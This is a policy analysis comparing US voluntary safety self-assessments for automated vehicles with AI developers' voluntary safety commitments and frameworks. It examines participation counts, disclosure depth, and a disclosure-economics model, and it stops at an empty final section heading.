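# US Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments for Automated Vehicles as a Precedent for Voluntary AI Safety Commitments

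## The vehicle self-assessment and the AI commitments

A Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA) is a public document in which a company developing self-driving vehicles explains its approach to safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, has invited companies to publish VSSAs since September 2017. NHTSA does not require or approve them, and a company may put its vehicles on the road without publishing one.

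Since July 2023, developers of the most capable AI models have made safety commitments on similar terms, first to the White House and then at an international summit in Seoul. The vehicle scheme is about six years older, and its longer record makes it a possible precedent for what voluntary AI commitments can and cannot do.

### What US law requires of a self-driving vehicle

American vehicle regulation relies on self-certification. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, NHTSA writes Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set minimum performance requirements for vehicles and equipment, and manufacturers certify that their products comply. NHTSA also runs its own compliance tests, but in a notice on self-certification, NHTSA (2020) restated its position that manufacturers need not design vehicles so that the agency's test procedures can be run on them.

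Once a manufacturer has certified a vehicle, it can sell the vehicle or drive it on public roads without further action from the agency. It can also add technology that no standard covers, as long as the addition creates no unreasonable safety risk and leaves the vehicle in compliance. This rule applies to an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set conditions, because the federal standards contain no performance requirement written for one. A company can therefore fit sensors and an ADS to a certified car and, if state law allows, start driving.

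The gap has a historical cause and a technical one. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) acknowledges that many of the standards date from decades when every vehicle had a human driver. The agency is still amending rules on windshield wipers, defrosters and gear-position displays for vehicles without one. The technical cause is harder to remove. The Safety Act requires standards to be practicable and stated in objective terms, which in practice means a repeatable test with a pass mark. NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), a proposal for a more demanding voluntary program, states that the data, methods and metrics for such a standard did not yet exist. In March 2026, NHTSA announced the start of a rulemaking on ADS performance.

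A robotaxi with no steering wheel or mirrors may fail the existing standards, in which case its maker has to ask NHTSA for an exemption, and the agency can attach conditions to how the vehicle operates. A robotaxi built from an ordinary certified car needs no exemption, even if its software is equally untried.

NHTSA has considerable power once vehicles are operating. Manufacturers must recall and repair any vehicle or equipment with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, and NHTSA treats an ADS as equipment. The agency can demand information, open investigations and oversee recalls. The robotaxi developers Pony.ai and Cruise recalled driving systems in 2022, and Cruise did so again in 2023. Since 2021 a binding order has required companies to report certain crashes. By NHTSA's count, its follow-up on those reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between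 June 2025 and July 2026, though the reports cover driver-assistance features as well as full driving systems. The weakness of these powers is their timing because, as NHTSA pointed out, a crash has to happen before anyone reports it.

### The 2017 guidance and the self-assessment

NHTSA's invitation to write self-assessments addresses the period before a crash, but only through information. The invitation comes from *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (ADS 2.0), which replaced a federal policy from the previous year. ADS 2.0 is still the operative guidance on self-assessments, although Fischer (2026) reports in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the agency is preparing a successor. It applies to levels 3 to 5 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 3, the car drives but a human must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, the car does all the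 driving within certain conditions, and at level 5 it does so everywhere.

The guidance sets out twelve safety elements: system safety; the operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the company designed the system); object and event detection and response; fallback to a safe state when something goes wrong; validation methods; the human-machine interface; cybersecurity; crashworthiness; behavior after a crash; data recording; consumer education and training; and compliance with federal, state and local laws.

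For most of these, NHTSA encourages companies to have a documented process of assessment, testing and validation, but it sets no pass marks. On fallback, for instance, it says a vehicle should be able to detect its own malfunction and reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop out of traffic, but it doesn't specify how reliably or how fast. NHTSA's reason is that no single standard exists for judging a company's methods, so each company is free to find its own. The agency also urged states not to write the guidance into their laws, a step that would have made the voluntary scheme compulsory.

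A VSSA is a company's public account of how it has dealt with the twelve elements. For each element, NHTSA encourages the company to state either that it considered the element during development or that the element does not apply. The agency also hopes for concise information about the company's approach, but says that the document should not be exhaustive and that companies should leave out confidential business information. NHTSA would like to see the assessment before testing and deployment begin, but does not ask companies to delay either one.

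To show what it had in mind, the agency worked out one element in NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template*. The example is crashworthiness, for an invented level 4 vehicle with four seats and two large doors. It suggests that the company provide:

- a summary of its crash simulations, component tests and physical tests, and of the benchmarks it used;
- summary information on how the design protects occupants, with more on impact directions and possibly rollover if the seating is unconventional;
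- a summary of measures for children under 12, such as detecting a child and anchoring a car seat;
- summary information on crash forces from other vehicles and on reducing injuries to pedestrians.

Nearly every line uses the word "summary", and none calls for a test result. NHTSA also chose crashworthiness for its example, the part of a self-driving vehicle that most resembles an ordinary car, and federal standards on occupant protection already cover much of it. It gave no comparable example for object detection or fallback, where developers had no federal standard to follow and readers would most need to see a good answer.

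Companies publish their self-assessments on their own websites. NHTSA links to them from a page called the VSSA Index, which it set up after the first self-assessment appeared and participants in an October 2017 workshop recommended a central list. The page, titled *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, has a notice that a listing is not federal endorsement or approval. When a link goes dead, the agency moves the company's name to a separate list, which now includes Uber, Lyft and Argo AI. In October 2024 the agency counted 59 companies in the field, 27 of which had at some point published a self-assessment or an equivalent web page.

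NHTSA says a VSSA should show the public, particularly states and consumers, that companies are considering safety, communicating and collaborating with the Department of Transportation (NHTSA's parent), encouraging the industry to establish its own safety norms, and building public trust through transparent testing and deployment. The agency adds that companies benefit by being able to showcase their approach without giving away intellectual property.

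Showing that a particular vehicle is safe is not one of the four, but readers may still use the documents for something close to that. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A VSSA*, a filing with which the agency renewed the scheme in 2025, states that issue permits to companies review the VSSA before granting one, and other readers consult it to identify risks. Some states therefore use a document that companies write to build trust when making an official decision.

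### The commitments of AI developers

The AI arrangements began in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

The companies committed to testing their models for dangerous capabilities and flaws, partly with outside testers, and to sharing information about risks with one another and with governments. They said they would protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They would also encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. They would develop ways for users to recognize AI-generated audio and images, and report publicly on their systems'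 capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. The last two commitments are broader. The companies would prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and threats to privacy, and build AI that helps with large problems such as disease and climate change. The text provides for no inspector or penalty. The companies said they intended the commitments to remain in effect until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

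Ten months later the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The first sixteen companies to sign were a partly different group, including developers from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. These commitments are narrower than the White House set but much more demanding in one respect. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating when a severe risk from a model would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that threshold.

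A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities would trigger which safeguards. Under a typical provision, the developer will guard a model's weights more closely and restrict what users can obtain from the model if tests indicate that it could give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Anthropic published such a policy in September 2023, before such policies became a common commitment at the Seoul summit. A developer issues a system card when it releases a particular model, to report what the model can do, which safety tests the developer ran and what the tests found.

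### Describing, promising and proving

The terms "safety commitments" and "safety disclosures", often used interchangeably for these documents, cover three different acts: describing a practice, making a promise and proving a claim. A company describes a practice when it writes that its vehicle pulls over and stops if a sensor fails. It makes a promise when it commits to keeping the human safety driver until the vehicle does this reliably. To prove that the vehicle does this reliably, the company has to provide the test records and an argument connecting them to the claim, in a form that others can challenge.

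A VSSA mostly describes how a company has considered safety. NHTSA's suggested acknowledgment is in the past tense (the element "was considered"), and the guidance doesn't ask for commitments about future conduct, so a company that follows it exactly makes no promise that it could later break. NHTSA has not always distinguished describing safety work from demonstrating safety. In its 2025 filing, the agency expects the VSSA to be a "high-level summary" of how companies are considering safety, but also presents it as a way for them to "demonstrate the safety of ADS". A summary of what a company considered cannot demonstrate that its system is safe. NHTSA also writes in the filing that it uses VSSAs as a starting point for meetings in which it learns about a developer's safety case, which suggests that it looks for evidence of safety elsewhere.

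A safety case is the closest thing the field has to proof. In its 2025 proposal, NHTSA defined it as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a specified environment. Safety cases are also used in aviation, nuclear energy and medical devices. Applicants to the proposed program would have had to submit their safety case to an independent assessor. NHTSA still declined to treat admission as an assurance of safety, because existing test methods cannot establish whether an ADS is safe. A document comes closer to proof the more an outsider could use it to find mistakes.

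The commitments AI developers sign are mostly promises, and signing them doesn't show whether a company has kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) tried to find out by scoring all sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 52 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 percent. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

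That zero is ambiguous because a score based on public disclosure cannot distinguish a company that guards its weights poorly from one that guards them well but prefers not to publish the details. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies that make public commitments should also disclose, without waiting for a request, how they meet them, in a way that others can verify.

The distinction also affects which comparisons are fair. Signing a White House commitment takes little work at the time, whereas NHTSA estimates that a VSSA takes about 600 hours to prepare. Comparing the number of AI signatories with the number of published self-assessments would therefore make the AI side look better than it should, because it compares promises with completed work. The closer counterpart of a VSSA is a system card, or the descriptive parts of a safety framework.

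### The argument from precedent

The case against relying on voluntary AI commitments, so far as it draws on the vehicle record, has six premises.

1. **Few take part.** When disclosure is optional, many of the companies that could publish do not. How true this is depends on which companies one counts as eligible.
2. **Those who do take part disclose little.** They write about intentions and processes, and leave out the results that would let a reader judge the system.
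3. **Nobody checks.** No regulator or independent body tests the claims against what the company does.
4. **The arrangement changes with governments.** Guidance that one administration issues without legislation, another can rewrite or abandon.
5. **It postpones binding rules.** This is a heavier charge than weakness, because a weak scheme that displaces nothing may still do some good. To establish it one has to show that regulators would have acted sooner without the voluntary scheme, and not merely that binding rules came late.
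6. **Frontier AI is alike enough for the lesson to carry over.** A car company faces recalls, state permits and crashes that anyone can see. If those pressures shaped how companies behaved under the voluntary scheme, its results may not transfer to developers who work without them.

If all six hold, governments should not accept voluntary commitments as a substitute for binding duties on AI developers. If only the first three and the sixth hold, the weaker conclusion is that the public can learn little from such commitments about whether a system is safe, though the commitments might still be worth having while legislators work on firmer rules.

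## Who took part, and how to count them

The participation rate is the share of eligible developers that delivered the requested disclosure. A company that promised a document but never published it does not count as a participant. For the vehicle scheme, the numerator is fairly easy to find because NHTSA keeps an index of the documents. The denominator is harder to find because ADS 2.0 invites any company that tests or deploys an automated driving system, and a list of those companies has to come from another source.

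### Four counts and their denominators

The usual substitute is the list of companies with a permit to test automated vehicles in California. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog used it in early 2018 in *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments*. At that point 49 companies held permits, and only Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, had published a self-assessment.

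In November 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates crashes and can recommend rules but not make them, also compared the number of self-assessments with the number of permit holders. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported the NTSB's figures as 16 and 62. In 2020, FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* gave 23 and 66. NHTSA first made its own count in October 2024, for its 2025 filing.

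| Date | Self-assessments | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 1 | 49 California permit holders | 2% |
| November 2019 | 16 | 62 California permit holders | 26% |
| 2020 | 23 | 66 California permit holders | 35% |
| October 2024 | 27 | 59 companies on NHTSA's combined list | 46% |

The rates climb steadily, but the last one has a different denominator from the others, and none of the denominators is quite right.

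The California list leaves out companies that test only in other states and includes some that do little testing. Of the 49 permit holders in early 2018, only 19 had to file the state's annual report on system failures during 2017. Dividing by 19 instead of 49 would raise the first rate from 2 to 5 percent. The count of publishers, however, is national. FreightWaves treats the 23 publishers as if all of them were among the 66 permit holders, but a company can publish a self-assessment without ever driving in California. The 26 and 35 percent figures are therefore upper limits on the share of permit holders that had published.

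NHTSA made its own count by combining its index of self-assessments with the lists of California permit holders and companies that had reported crashes under the 2021 federal order. It then removed companies that no longer operated in the United States, which left 59.

This method biases the publication rate upward, because a company that has published is listed automatically, while one that has not is listed only if it has a California permit or has reported a crash. The list would omit, for example, a truck developer that tests in Texas, has had no reportable crash and has published nothing. On the other hand, some of the 59 companies may have been too young to have much to publish. NHTSA did not expect all 32 companies that had not published to do so, partly because the companies and their systems differed in maturity.

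The numerator of 27 is also high, because it includes two ordinary web pages without a structured self-assessment and four links that no longer worked. Without those six, 21 of 59 companies (36 percent) had published a self-assessment.

These rates are not adjusted for how much each company drives, so Waymo counts the same as a start-up with one test car. A rate based on miles driven on public roads could look quite different. With that reservation, the counts support a moderate version of the premise that few companies take part. By every available count, fewer than half of the eligible companies had published a self-assessment, even seven years after the invitation.

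### When the documents appeared

The 2025 filing also contains a table of publication dates, which lists one document from 2018, one from 2019, three from 2020, four from 2021, two from 2022, six from 2023 and four from 2024. The table is easy to misread as a history of the scheme, showing a slow start followed by growing interest.

The early figures cannot be an accurate record of first publications. *Perspective on Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments* (Williams, 2019), a presentation by an NHTSA official, listed 16 self-assessments that were public by June 2019. An undated NHTSA news release, *U.S. Department of Transportation Recognizes Companies for Publicly Releasing AV Safety Self-Assessments*, named 12 companies that had published self-assessments, six of them since late 2018.

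Part of the gap exists because NHTSA removed defunct companies before counting. But ten of the 16 documents that Williams listed still had live entries in August 2026, including those of Waymo, Ford, GM, Nvidia and Zoox. NHTSA may have used the date of whichever version of each document it found online in 2024. If so, the table conflicts with the same filing's statement that the agency knew of no company that had updated its full self-assessment.

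The separate counts show that most self-assessments came out early, the opposite of what NHTSA's table seems to show. The total rose from one in early 2018 to 16 in June 2019, stayed there until November, and reached 23 in 2020. By August 2026, NHTSA's index had 35 names, including those with dead links. A joint document by Mercedes-Benz and Bosch was on Williams's list but is no longer on the page, which brings the total to 36. Unless other entries have also disappeared, 23 self-assessments came out in the first three years and about 13 in the next six.

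### The index in 2026

Of the 35 names on the index in August 2026, 26 had live links and nine did not. Neither number measures how many active developers take part, because a web page can stay online after the project it describes has ended. The 26 still include Apple, which abandoned its car project in 2024, and Ike, a truck developer that Nuro bought in 2020. GM is also among them, although it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024 and now concentrates on automated driving for private cars.

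The index is also missing some active companies. Tesla, which began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, is on neither list. NHTSA keeps no public list of companies that haven't published an assessment, so a reader would notice Tesla's absence only by looking for it.

The ratio of the 26 live entries to the 59 companies of 2024, 44 percent, means little because the entries include companies that have left the field and the company count is nearly two years older.

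### What NHTSA expected, and what a document costs

Federal agencies that ask the public for information have to estimate how many will respond and how much work responding will take. NHTSA's estimate fell from 60 respondents a year to 20, and then to four.

When NHTSA reduced its annual forecast to 20 in its 2021 *Supporting Statement*, it still expected 60 companies to publish, but assumed that each would do so once every three years instead of annually. The reduction to four in 2025 was a real loss of confidence, because it lowered the forecast over three years from 60 documents to 12. It followed a period, 2022 to 2024, for which NHTSA's table lists 12 documents, a fifth of the earlier forecast. Some of those may be new versions of older ones.

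NHTSA estimates that each self-assessment takes 600 hours, including 90 each for fallback, validation methods and data recording, and 25 for crashworthiness, the element its template covers. At $117.66 an hour, the estimated cost of employing an engineering manager in the car industry, that comes to $70,596.

This estimate covers only writing and publishing. NHTSA removed the safety work from it in 2021, which is reasonable because a responsible developer has to do that work anyway. The estimate also leaves out any harm to the company from what it reveals, such as a detail that helps a competitor or a sentence that a plaintiff's lawyer can quote after a crash. The 600 hours amount to 15 weeks of one manager's time, which is little for a company that runs a fleet of test vehicles, so the time needed for writing doesn't explain well why so many companies published nothing.

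### Why silence was affordable

Economic theory gives reason to expect far more disclosure than this. In 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* showed that when sellers can prove the quality of their goods, nearly all of them will do so even if no law requires it. Economists call this result unravelling, because each group of sellers that discloses makes it harder for the rest to stay silent.

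Suppose, for example, that driving systems' quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. A developer that publishes gets a reputation equal to its score, while readers assume a silent developer has the average score of all silent developers.

If nobody publishes, every developer has a reputation of 50. A developer with a score of 80 gains 30 points by publishing, and every other developer above 50 also gains. Once they have published, the remaining developers' scores range from 0 to 50 and average 25, so those between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing. The average then drops to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on, until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain.

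Boyan Jovanovic added a cost in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982). Call it *c*, measured in the same points as reputation, and let *t* be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Everyone below *t* is silent, so readers give each of them the average of that group, *t*/2. A developer exactly at *t* would get *t* − *c* by publishing. It is indifferent when the two are equal:

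*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

Developers with scores below 2*c* stay silent, where *c* is the number of points a developer loses by publishing. If *c* is 10, the threshold is 20 and readers give silent developers a 10. A developer with a score of 30 publishes because it keeps 20 points. A developer with a score of 15 would keep only 5, so it stays silent. Since scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the participation rate is 100 − 2*c* percent, as long as *c* is no more than 50. In this example it is 80 percent.

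The formula can also be used to calculate the cost of publishing from the share of developers that publish. NHTSA's rate of 46 percent implies a cost of 27 points, and the 26 percent of November 2019 implies 37. Even 27 points is more than a quarter of the entire difference in reputation between the worst system and the best. For $70,596 to be that large a share, the entire difference would have to be worth only about $260,000 to a developer, which is hard to believe of companies that hope to sell rides or freight to the public. If the difference were worth $10 million, the cost would be 0.7 points and about 99 percent of developers would publish.

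Either publishing a self-assessment has hidden costs far larger than NHTSA estimated, or the conditions for unravelling are missing. Good evidence supports the second explanation.

The most important condition is that a developer can prove its claims. In the example, a developer with a score of 20 cannot pass itself off as an 80, but in a self-assessment it can come close, because the guidance contains no measure of success and NHTSA does not evaluate the result. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* links this lack of evaluation to the fact that many of the reports have no meaningful safety or technical information. When good and bad developers can publish much the same text, readers have no reason to think better of a company for publishing. They still assume that the developer with a score of 80 is an average 50, so it has no reason to publish and the process never starts.

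Unravelling also depends on readers who notice when a company hasn't published a self-assessment and penalize it. Few people looked at the index, which had 33,832 page views from January 2018 to late December 2020 by NHTSA's count, or about 31 a day for all the companies together. There was also no official penalty, since NHTSA had no mechanism to compel a self-assessment. States can discourage companies from staying silent by reading the self-assessment before issuing a permit, but the NTSB found that many states had no safety requirements that a developer must meet before testing, so a company could test in one of those states instead.

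Readers can infer bad results from a company's silence only if they also know that it has results to report. A two-year-old developer that has done little testing on public roads may be silent only because it has no results yet. Outsiders cannot easily tell it from a developer with bad results, so they cannot fairly assume the worst about either.

Because these conditions don't hold, silence is weak evidence about any particular company. In the example, every silent developer is worse than every developer that publishes, but nothing supports that conclusion about the 32 silent companies on NHTSA's list. Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, was among the first dozen companies to publish a self-assessment.

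A company that published could expect some good publicity, such as the news release in which NHTSA thanked the first 12 by name. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog was surprised that so few companies wanted even that. Many stayed away because publishing brought a modest burden and little reward, while staying silent brought almost no penalty. The low turnout is therefore evidence about one kind of voluntary scheme, in which nobody can check companies' claims and readers seldom notice which companies haven't published. A voluntary scheme with checkable claims and attentive buyers or permit offices might do much better.

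### How many AI developers delivered

Unlike the vehicle scheme, the AI commitments had signatories. The sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments included most of the best-known Western developers, and four more companies joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) covers only organizations that agreed, so it is less clear what share of the invited companies signed. In any case, the participation rate depends on how many signatories published the promised safety framework, which was due by February 10, 2025.

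*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names twelve companies that have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

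METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) also gives a total of twelve, as of December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise found that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had no framework.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent count that covers a different group. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, and assesses nine leading developers on evidence up to June 3, 2026. Five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have published frameworks. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) have none, and the institute urges Mistral to publish a full one.

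| Group | Published a framework | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 signatories, December 2025 | 10 | 63% |
| Four later signatories, December 2025 | 2 | 50% |
| All 20 signatories, December 2025 | 12 | 60% |
| Nine leading developers, June 2026 | 5 | 56% |

Many companies left the work until the end. More than half of the frameworks came out in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), although any published in January or early February were still on time.

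The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original sixteen companies just after the deadline and found that ten, including xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, breaks down the watchdog's results into six companies that had fully complied, four that had partly complied and six that had fallen short. An earlier version of METR's list had only a draft from xAI and nothing from Nvidia, but both later published the frameworks that METR now counts.

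The companies that were furthest behind seem to have stayed behind. Six of the original sixteen fell short in February 2025, and ten months later six of the sixteen still had no framework that METR would count: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. By June 2026 Zhipu, by then renamed, was almost 16 months late. In the vehicle scheme, too, companies published many documents in the early years and few afterward.

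The two schemes had produced similar numbers of documents at a similar age. Vehicle developers had published 16 self-assessments 21 months after NHTSA's invitation, and AI developers had published 12 frameworks 19 months after Seoul. The publication rates differ more: AI developers reached 60 percent within those 19 months, while vehicle developers reached 46 percent only after seven years. Much of this difference comes from the denominator, because the AI rate is a share of companies that had already volunteered, while the vehicle rates are shares of companies that had promised nothing, many of which may never have considered publishing.

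The Future of Life Institute's group is a somewhat fairer match, because it includes two developers that never signed, Alibaba and DeepSeek. But it has only nine members, all prominent, whereas California's permit list includes many small companies. The rate among all companies that train large AI models would probably be lower than 56 percent.

One practical advantage of the signatures was a public list of companies that had promised a document by a known date, which let METR and the Midas Project name those that had not delivered. Nobody could do this for self-driving vehicles, because no company had promised anything. In terms of the unravelling argument, readers of the AI commitments can at least see which companies are silent. Being named was evidently not enough of a penalty to make the last six companies publish.

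A published framework also doesn't prove much by itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* scored the twelve frameworks and found a median score of about 18 percent.

Voluntary action by AI developers is also getting harder to measure. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. A developer that publishes a framework in 2026 may be keeping its Seoul promise late, preparing for a legal duty, or both.

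## What the documents disclose

A company that publishes a self-assessment counts as a participant whether it describes its testing in two sentences or twenty pages. Comparing what companies reveal also requires looking at disclosure depth, the extent to which a document gives evidence that an outsider could test rather than only describing intentions.

### A ladder of disclosure

Disclosure depth works like a ladder with five rungs. Suppose a company is writing about how its car brakes for a pedestrian who steps into the road:

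| Rung | What the company publishes |
|---|---|
| Topic mentioned | It considers pedestrian safety a priority. |
| Process described | It simulates pedestrians crossing at different speeds and angles. |
| Result reported | The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 simulated crossings. |
| Result reported against a threshold | The company required at least 19 of 20, so the car failed. |
| Data released | Anyone can download the records of all 20 crossings. |

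The figure of 17 out of 20 comes from the NTSB's report on the Uber crash in Tempe. It is the result of a simulation of Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which was inactive while Uber's system was driving. The pass mark of 19 is fictional.

More specific disclosures give readers more ways to find fault. If a company says only that it considers pedestrian safety a priority, nobody can show that it doesn't. If it describes its simulations, a reader can object that none of the simulated pedestrians cross outside a crosswalk. Results let readers compare the company with others, and a threshold shows what it considers good enough. Full records can also change how a result looks. In the Tempe simulation, the count of 17 out of 20 doesn't show that the three collisions all happened at less than 10 mph.

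The ladder measures how testable a company's claims are, and a company that discloses little may still have a safe car. A company can also report only its most favorable test, or choose the pass mark after seeing the result. A pass mark is therefore most informative when the company announces it before testing.

The step from describing a process to reporting results matters most, because a company can truthfully describe rules it barely enforces. Before the Tempe crash, Uber banned its test drivers from using phones, had cameras pointing at them and had a policy of drug testing. A self-assessment published in February 2018 could truthfully have listed all three. But the NTSB found that Uber tested for drugs only sporadically and that supervisors rarely looked at the camera footage. Uber could not document how often they did. On the night of the crash, the driver's account was streaming a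 television show throughout her 39 minutes on public roads. If Uber had needed to publish a result, such as the share of shifts for which a supervisor had reviewed the footage, it would have had to measure that share and would have found it was very low.

### Validation methods in practice

Validation methods, one of the twelve elements of ADS 2.0, are the ways a company establishes that its driving system works as intended. NHTSA's guidance recommends testing normal driving, crash avoidance and fallback, using some combination of simulation, test tracks and public roads. The company may do the testing itself or hire a third party. Because the guidance sets no pass marks, a company can cover the element fully without publishing any test results.

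Apple's February 2019 self-assessment, for example, covers its whole program in seven pages. Apple explained that it tested its software in simulation and on closed courses before using it on public roads, but did not disclose how many tests it ran or how the cars performed. For validation methods, the document reaches the "process described" level, but only in outline.

Waymo (2017), the first self-assessment that any company published, gave a much fuller account. It explained how Waymo's engineers used simulation, a private test track and public roads, and reported 2.5 billion simulated miles in 2016 and more than 3.5 million miles on public roads over eight years. It also listed 28 driving behaviors that NHTSA had recommended testing and 19 that Waymo had added. Readers can check such a list for missing situations, which they cannot do with Apple's document.

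Still, neither the mileage nor the list is a test result. Mileage measures how much testing a company did, not how well its vehicles performed. Waymo did not give the share of simulated encounters that ended in a collision, or the score a behavior needed before the company considered it ready. Its validation section is far more useful than Apple's, but both are on the same rung of the ladder because they describe testing without giving results. The ladder is too coarse to separate a good description from a poor one.

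Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, organized its report around its safety case framework, which has five main principles, instead of following NHTSA's twelve elements in order (Aurora, 2022). It kept that structure in a later report (Aurora, 2025). The structure connects each practice to a claim about safety, so readers can ask what evidence supports the claim. But it doesn't supply that evidence, and a framework without test results only describes a process.

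Waymo eventually published results as well, but outside its self-assessment. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, 2020) came out a month after a new edition of the company's safety report (Waymo, 2020) and covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix. It lists 47 collisions and minor contacts. Eighteen happened on the road, and the other 29 come from simulations of what the car would have done if its safety driver had not taken over. Including the simulated events makes the record more accurate, because an alert safety driver would otherwise make the software look better than it was.

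The paper also compares Waymo's collisions with national statistics and finds that Waymo's cars had no crashes of some common types, including running off the road and hitting fixed objects. The comparison provides a benchmark against human drivers, but it doesn't show how bad the results would have had to be for Waymo to stop.

Waymo now also releases safety data. The release notes for its online safety data hub, Waymo (2025), list downloadable files with miles driven in each location, individual crashes, and comparisons with benchmark crash rates. Each crash has an identifier from NHTSA's crash-reporting order, so researchers can partly check this voluntary disclosure by matching crashes to the reports that Waymo was required to file.

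Waymo has disclosed more than its self-assessment contains. However, little of the credit for its data hub belongs to the self-assessment scheme, because ADS 2.0 includes no request for one.

### What outside readers found

Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator who worked on the Tempe crash, gave the best-known judgment of the documents in November 2019, when he said that some had a good amount of detail while others "read like marketing brochures". The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019) repeated the remark from Automotive News. The following year, FreightWaves quoted him calling some "quite detailed and technical" and others marketing brochures. He also pointed out that NHTSA's guidance has no metrics for its safety goals.

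Becic did not say which documents he meant or how many were in each group. The NTSB was no more specific in its crash report, where it found that the self-assessments varied considerably in detail and choice of topics. It blamed the scheme being voluntary, NHTSA's cursory guidance and the lack of any assessment of the documents. These causes plausibly explain why companies could publish thin documents, but they applied equally to Waymo and Apple, so they don't explain why one company wrote so much more than another.

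Other published readings are mostly informal. Traffic Technology Today compared the first three self-assessments, from Waymo, Ford and GM, and found that the companies were taking very similar approaches. Each was testing a level 4 vehicle in a mapped and bounded part of a city. The comparison is useful for understanding what the industry was building, but it provides little evidence of whether the technology worked.

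The Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress* checked BMW's document against NHTSA's list and found that it covered all twelve elements with minor modifications. It was only the second self-assessment to focus explicitly on level 3, where a human must be ready to take over. Coverage is not depth, however. A company can cover all twelve elements by mentioning each of them once. (BMW's document appears on neither of NHTSA's lists of August 2026, which raises the number of companies known to have published one from 36 to 37.)

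None of these readings applied a coding scheme to a defined sample, as a formal content analysis would. They support the claim that quality varied widely and that some documents were poor, but they don't show what proportion were poor, so they don't establish that most self-assessments are marketing brochures.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, welcomed NHTSA's plan to renew the scheme. But it objected that NHTSA does not ask companies to explain in their self-assessments how they will collect and share information "that could validate or contradict safety claims". It wanted each company to describe how and where it would publish data on crashes and exposure, beyond what California or the federal government requires.

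Exposure is the amount of driving, usually measured in miles, and readers need it as well as the number of crashes to calculate a crash rate. If two companies each report ten crashes, but one drove a million miles and the other ten million, the first has a crash rate ten times as high. In 2017, Waymo published only its miles, so readers could not calculate a rate. Even with both figures, a fair comparison has to account for where and when the cars drove.

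The IIHS proposal would have been easy for NHTSA to adopt, since a company would only have had to describe its plans. Readers could later have held a company to its plan to share data, though the plan would not have guaranteed that the company would share it. NHTSA called the comment a valuable resource but declined to make any changes. It explained that new recommendations would require revising ADS 2.0, which it had published seven years earlier, and that no revision was underway.

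### Whether companies updated them

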